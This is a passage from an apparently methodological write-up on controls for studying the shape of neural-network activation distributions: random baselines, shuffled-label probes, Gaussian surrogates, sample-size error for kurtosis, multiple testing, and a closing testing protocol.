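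Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. They fixed either its dictionary or its encoder at random values, or let the dictionary move only a little from its random starting point. Their best random baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90 for the trained SAEs), probing with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and targeted editing (0.73 against 0.72). The equivalent for a shape search is to run the same labelling, probing and steering tests on randomly chosen directions and on the directions with the heaviest tails.

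Randomly rotating a layer's activations, as Elhage and colleagues did with the residual stream, can also show whether the layer's neuron axes are special. If the activations are just as heavy-tailed along the rotated axes, the heavy tails are a property of the whole layer, perhaps because some tokens have longer vectors, and not of particular neurons. This control requires no retraining and very little computation.

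Shuffled labels test the probe. In the simplest version, one shuffles the labels of all the texts, and a score that stays above chance reveals a leak, such as duplicate texts in the training and test data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a stricter version. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it occurred, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising words. The accuracies for activations from ELMo, an early language model, were:

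| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The MLP was 0.1 points better on the real task but much better at memorising, so we can learn little about the activations from its small advantage. Shape statistics also make a probe more flexible by giving it more inputs. If adding them improves its score on random labels as much as on real ones, the gain comes from that flexibility.

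A probe with high accuracy can still have almost no selectivity under this test. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes on 25 models to identify a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". In early layers, the linear probes were right 80% to 100% of the time in English, but selectivity was close to zero. For grammatical form, such as past tense, selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6. But the test is not infallible. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that other evidence suggested was very selective still scored 74% on randomly assigned part-of-speech labels. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

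To rule out the mean and covariance as the explanation, one can replace the real activations with Gaussian surrogates. If μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix, a surrogate is

x′ = μ + Lε

where LLᵀ = Σ and ε is a vector of independent standard Gaussian draws. Every projection of the surrogates has the same mean and variance as the real data but no skewness or excess kurtosis, apart from sampling error. For a classification task, each class needs its own μ and Σ. If the shape statistics improve the probe just as much on surrogates, differences in mean or covariance are responsible.

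This control is especially useful for pooled histograms. In the toy table with one coordinate that is always large, the surrogates would have the same long tail across coordinates, because the tail comes entirely from the means. Surrogates also remove differences in vector length between tokens. Rescaling each surrogate to the length of a real token's vector would show how much of the remaining shape comes from those differences.

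Finally, the texts in the two classes should match in length and in how common their tokens are. The length of a text limits its kurtosis, just as the number of coordinates limits pooled kurtosis. A text of 20 tokens can't have an excess kurtosis above about 15 along any direction, while a text of 200 tokens can reach 195. A classifier could therefore use kurtosis to tell long texts from short ones. Rare tokens can produce extreme activations, and Li and Subramani found that probes were much more accurate on common words.

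Even the last token can reveal a text's label. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, AI-written texts tended to end with a full stop and human ones with a space. An SAE feature that responded mainly to punctuation distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) checks for such shortcuts by comparing its probes with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens.

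When examples can't be matched exactly, researchers can shuffle labels only among similar ones. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with states from earlier in the reasoning, so a probe could score well from position alone. The study therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes scored higher than these controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A study of distribution shape could shuffle labels among texts of similar length and token frequency.

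### How many tokens are enough?

Even a well-controlled comparison fails if the statistics are too noisy. For n independent draws from a Gaussian, the standard error is about √(6/n) for skewness and √(24/n) for kurtosis. The 24 appears because the error in the kurtosis is roughly the average of z⁴ − 6z² + 3, which has a variance of 24 when z is Gaussian. The standard error of kurtosis is therefore about 0.15 with 1,000 tokens and 0.05 with 10,000.

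With heavy tails, the error depends on the eighth power of the activations, and the formula can be wildly optimistic. Take a neuron whose activations are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, except that one feature adds 20. The feature is active on one token in 10,000. The neuron's true excess kurtosis is 14.8, but a sample of 10,000 tokens could give very different answers:

| Active tokens in the sample | Probability | Estimated excess kurtosis |
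|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | about 0 |
| 1 | 37% | about 15 |
| 2 | 18% | about 27 |
| 3 or more | 8% | about 38 or more |

The actual standard error is about 13, more than 250 times what the Gaussian formula gives. In over a third of samples, the neuron looks Gaussian. A sample of a million tokens would include about 100 on which the neuron is active, which would reduce the standard error to about 1.4.

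That still assumes tokens are independent, which they are not. A feature for chess openings might be active ten times in one article and then not again for thousands of articles. If the active tokens always come in groups of ten, a million tokens contain only about ten groups, and the standard error rises to about 4. The usual remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole texts instead of single tokens and recalculates the statistic each time. But a bootstrap can't detect a feature that was never active in the sample. If a feature was active on none of 10,000 independent tokens, its true rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000.

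Liu and Han fitted ICA to a million activations in each layer. In a sample of that size, a feature as rare as the rarest in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data would be active on only about three tokens. It would be active on about 316 of the 100 million tokens that Gurnee and colleagues used.

Wasserstein distance is much more stable, but mainly because rare values affect it less. The neuron in the table has a distance of only about 0.02, less than the 0.050 that Sawmya and colleagues measured for a neuron chosen at random. A researcher looking for rare features therefore needs a tail-sensitive statistic and a large corpus.

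### Testing thousands of neurons

GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 MLP neurons. If they were all exactly Gaussian, a test at the usual 5% level would label about 4,900 of them non-Gaussian, nearly four times as many as Gurnee and colleagues found to be universal. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a neuron counts as non-Gaussian only if its p-value is below about 1 in 2 million.

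That is impractical if the p-values come from simulated controls. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes, the lowest possible p-value from B simulations is 1/(B + 1), so about 2 million simulations would be needed. An alternative that needs far fewer is to record the highest kurtosis among all the neurons in each simulation. If a real neuron's kurtosis exceeds this maximum in each of 20 simulations, its p-value is 1/21, or just under 5%, which already accounts for the number of neurons.

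With a very large corpus, by contrast, nearly every real neuron would differ significantly from a Gaussian, because the standard error of a Gaussian neuron's kurtosis is about 0.0005 at 100 million independent tokens. A significant result would then hardly help in choosing which neurons to study. A more useful measure is how far a neuron's kurtosis exceeds that of random directions in the same layer or of neurons in a random network.

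Ranking also favours neurons that score high by chance. If many neurons resembled the one in the table, the top of a ranking based on 10,000 tokens would mostly contain neurons whose feature happened to occur three or more times. Calculating the ranking on one set of texts and checking it on another would reveal this.

### A short protocol

A researcher who browses histograms for ideas doesn't need all of these precautions, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such exploratory work from its recommendations. The precautions become necessary when someone claims that shape adds something. The numerical thresholds below are judgement calls, but fixing them in advance matters more than their exact values.

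1. Choose the models, layers, directions and shape statistics before looking at any test results. Use at least two families of models and about 100 labelled tasks.
2. Divide whole documents into four sets: unlabelled texts for finding directions and ranking neurons, and labelled texts for training, validation and testing. Match the classes for length and token frequency.
3. Let validation data choose the best baseline from linear, quadratic, MLP, attention-based and SAE probes, and from probes that use the mean and variance along the same directions as the shape statistics. Then add the shape statistics to the options and repeat the choice.
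4. Count an average gain of at least 0.01 in test AUROC as a success if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. If the gains vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.03, 113 independent tasks would give a standard error of about 0.003, which is precise enough. For the claim about cost, require a score within 0.01 of the best baseline with half the labels or a tenth of the computation.
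5. Repeat the test with shuffled labels, Gaussian surrogates and a random network. Also plant an artificial difference in kurtosis between two classes with the same mean and covariance, to check that the method can detect one.
6. For nominated neurons, replace their activations with values from closely matched prompts, and check that later neurons stay within their normal ranges. Count a neuron as important if this affects the behaviour more than it does for 95% of random neurons in the same layer with a similar variance and firing rate. By chance, about 5 in 100 would qualify, so require at least 15, and report how many of these the probes and SAEs had also found.

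The clearest evidence against shape would be if the method detected the planted difference but added nothing to the real tasks once the baselines included means and variances. If a gain appears but is just as large with Gaussian surrogates, it comes from the mean and covariance. Using shape to decide where to look would not be justified if ranking by variance or firing rate found as many important neurons, or if the SAEs had already found nearly all of them without using more resources.
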